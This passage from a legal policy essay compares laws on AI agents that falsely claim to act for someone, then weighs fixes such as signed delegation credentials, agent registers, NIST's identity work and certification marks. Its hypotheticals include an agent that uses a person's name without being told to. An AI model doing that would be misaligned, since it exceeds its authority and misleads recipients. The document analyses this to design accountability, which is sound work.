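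These laws require intent, which limits their reach. A deployer who tells an agent to sign the citizen's name may be guilty, but one who asks only for help opposing a policy probably isn't, even if the agent then uses someone's name without being told to. Prosecutors also have to decide that a forged comment is worth pursuing.

### How these laws differ from false endorsement

| Law | Who enforces it | What they must show | Must people know the name? | Must the agent be selling something? |
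|---|---|---|---|---|
| False endorsement | The person named, if they have a commercial interest | Likely confusion about affiliation or approval | Usually | Some link to goods or services; courts disagree how much |
| Warranty of authority | Whoever relied on the claim | False authority, reliance and loss | No | No |
| FTC rule | The FTC | A false claim to be, or be linked to, a business or government body | No | The claim must be likely to affect conduct regarding goods or services |
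| AB 489 | California licensing boards | Terms that imply a health care license | No name needed | No |
| UK 2024 Act | The CMA and local authorities | A false approval claim made to consumers | No | It must be promoting or supplying a product |
| New York impersonation law | Prosecutors | Intent to gain a benefit, injure or defraud | No | No |

A false endorsement claim requires more of the plaintiff than most of these laws do, but it lets the novelist sue without relying on anyone else. Under the FTC rule or the UK Act, the shop can only complain to an agency and hope it acts. The warranty could give a publisher a reason to sue and a reason to tell the novelist about the emails.

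### Proving that an agent has authority

Recipients could avoid many of these disputes by asking for proof of authority. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes giving agents digital credentials that show who authorized them. The principal would use a secret key that only it holds to sign a statement that identifies the agent and states what it may do and when its permission ends. A recipient would check the signature with the matching public key and confirm that the principal had not withdrawn permission.

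A publisher given such a credential would not need to rely on apparent authority. The proposal compares the credential to the security procedures that businesses can agree on under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law adopted by 49 states. But the signature proves only that the key's holder signed the statement. The publisher would still need a trustworthy source, such as a directory run by an authors' society, to know that the key belonged to the novelist. The publisher could also infer little from a missing credential until most genuine representatives used them.

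Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can show that someone gave an agent technical permission, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the permission was valid. For example, an employee with access to a company's systems might give an agent permission to sign contracts that the employee has no power to sign. Blycha and colleagues propose an independent register that links each agent to an identified person or company, with software checking each action against machine-readable legal terms. They list participants outside the system as one of its limits. A dishonest deployer has no reason to register, so the register would help publishers only if they refused to deal with unregistered agents.

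Desai (2026) is more optimistic about ordinary software engineering. He argues that client-server systems, in which one computer asks another for data or services, already address several of the concerns about AI agents, arguably more strongly than the law disciplines human agents. His argument is persuasive where the agent must use a system that the principal or recipient controls. A shop could let approved agents place orders through its own system and reject all other requests. But an email inbox accepts messages from almost anyone, and the agent in the novelist example only needs to send email.

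In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents. It proposed a project to test ways of using existing standards to identify agents, limit what they may do and record their actions. The paper concentrated on organizations' own systems, where the operator already knows which agents it runs, whereas publishers and officials have to judge agents that belong to strangers.

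A certification mark could help with those strangers. Its owner lets others use it to show that their goods or services meet a standard, as the UL mark shows that electrical products meet safety standards. Under the Lanham Act, the owner must control how others use the mark, may not sell the certified goods or services itself, and must certify anyone who meets the standard. An independent body could certify agents whose deployers obtain written permission before contacting anyone in a principal's name.

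If an uncertified agent displayed the mark, the certifier could sue for infringement even if no one had heard of the person the agent claimed to represent. Jane Smith, the unknown writer, would benefit from a lawsuit she could not easily win herself. The United Kingdom already bans displaying a trust mark to consumers without authorization.

But a logo is easy to copy into an email, and a general mark would show only that the agent's deployer normally asks for permission. The publisher would still need to know whether the novelist had agreed, so the mark would have to link to a record that names the novelist and that the novelist can cancel.
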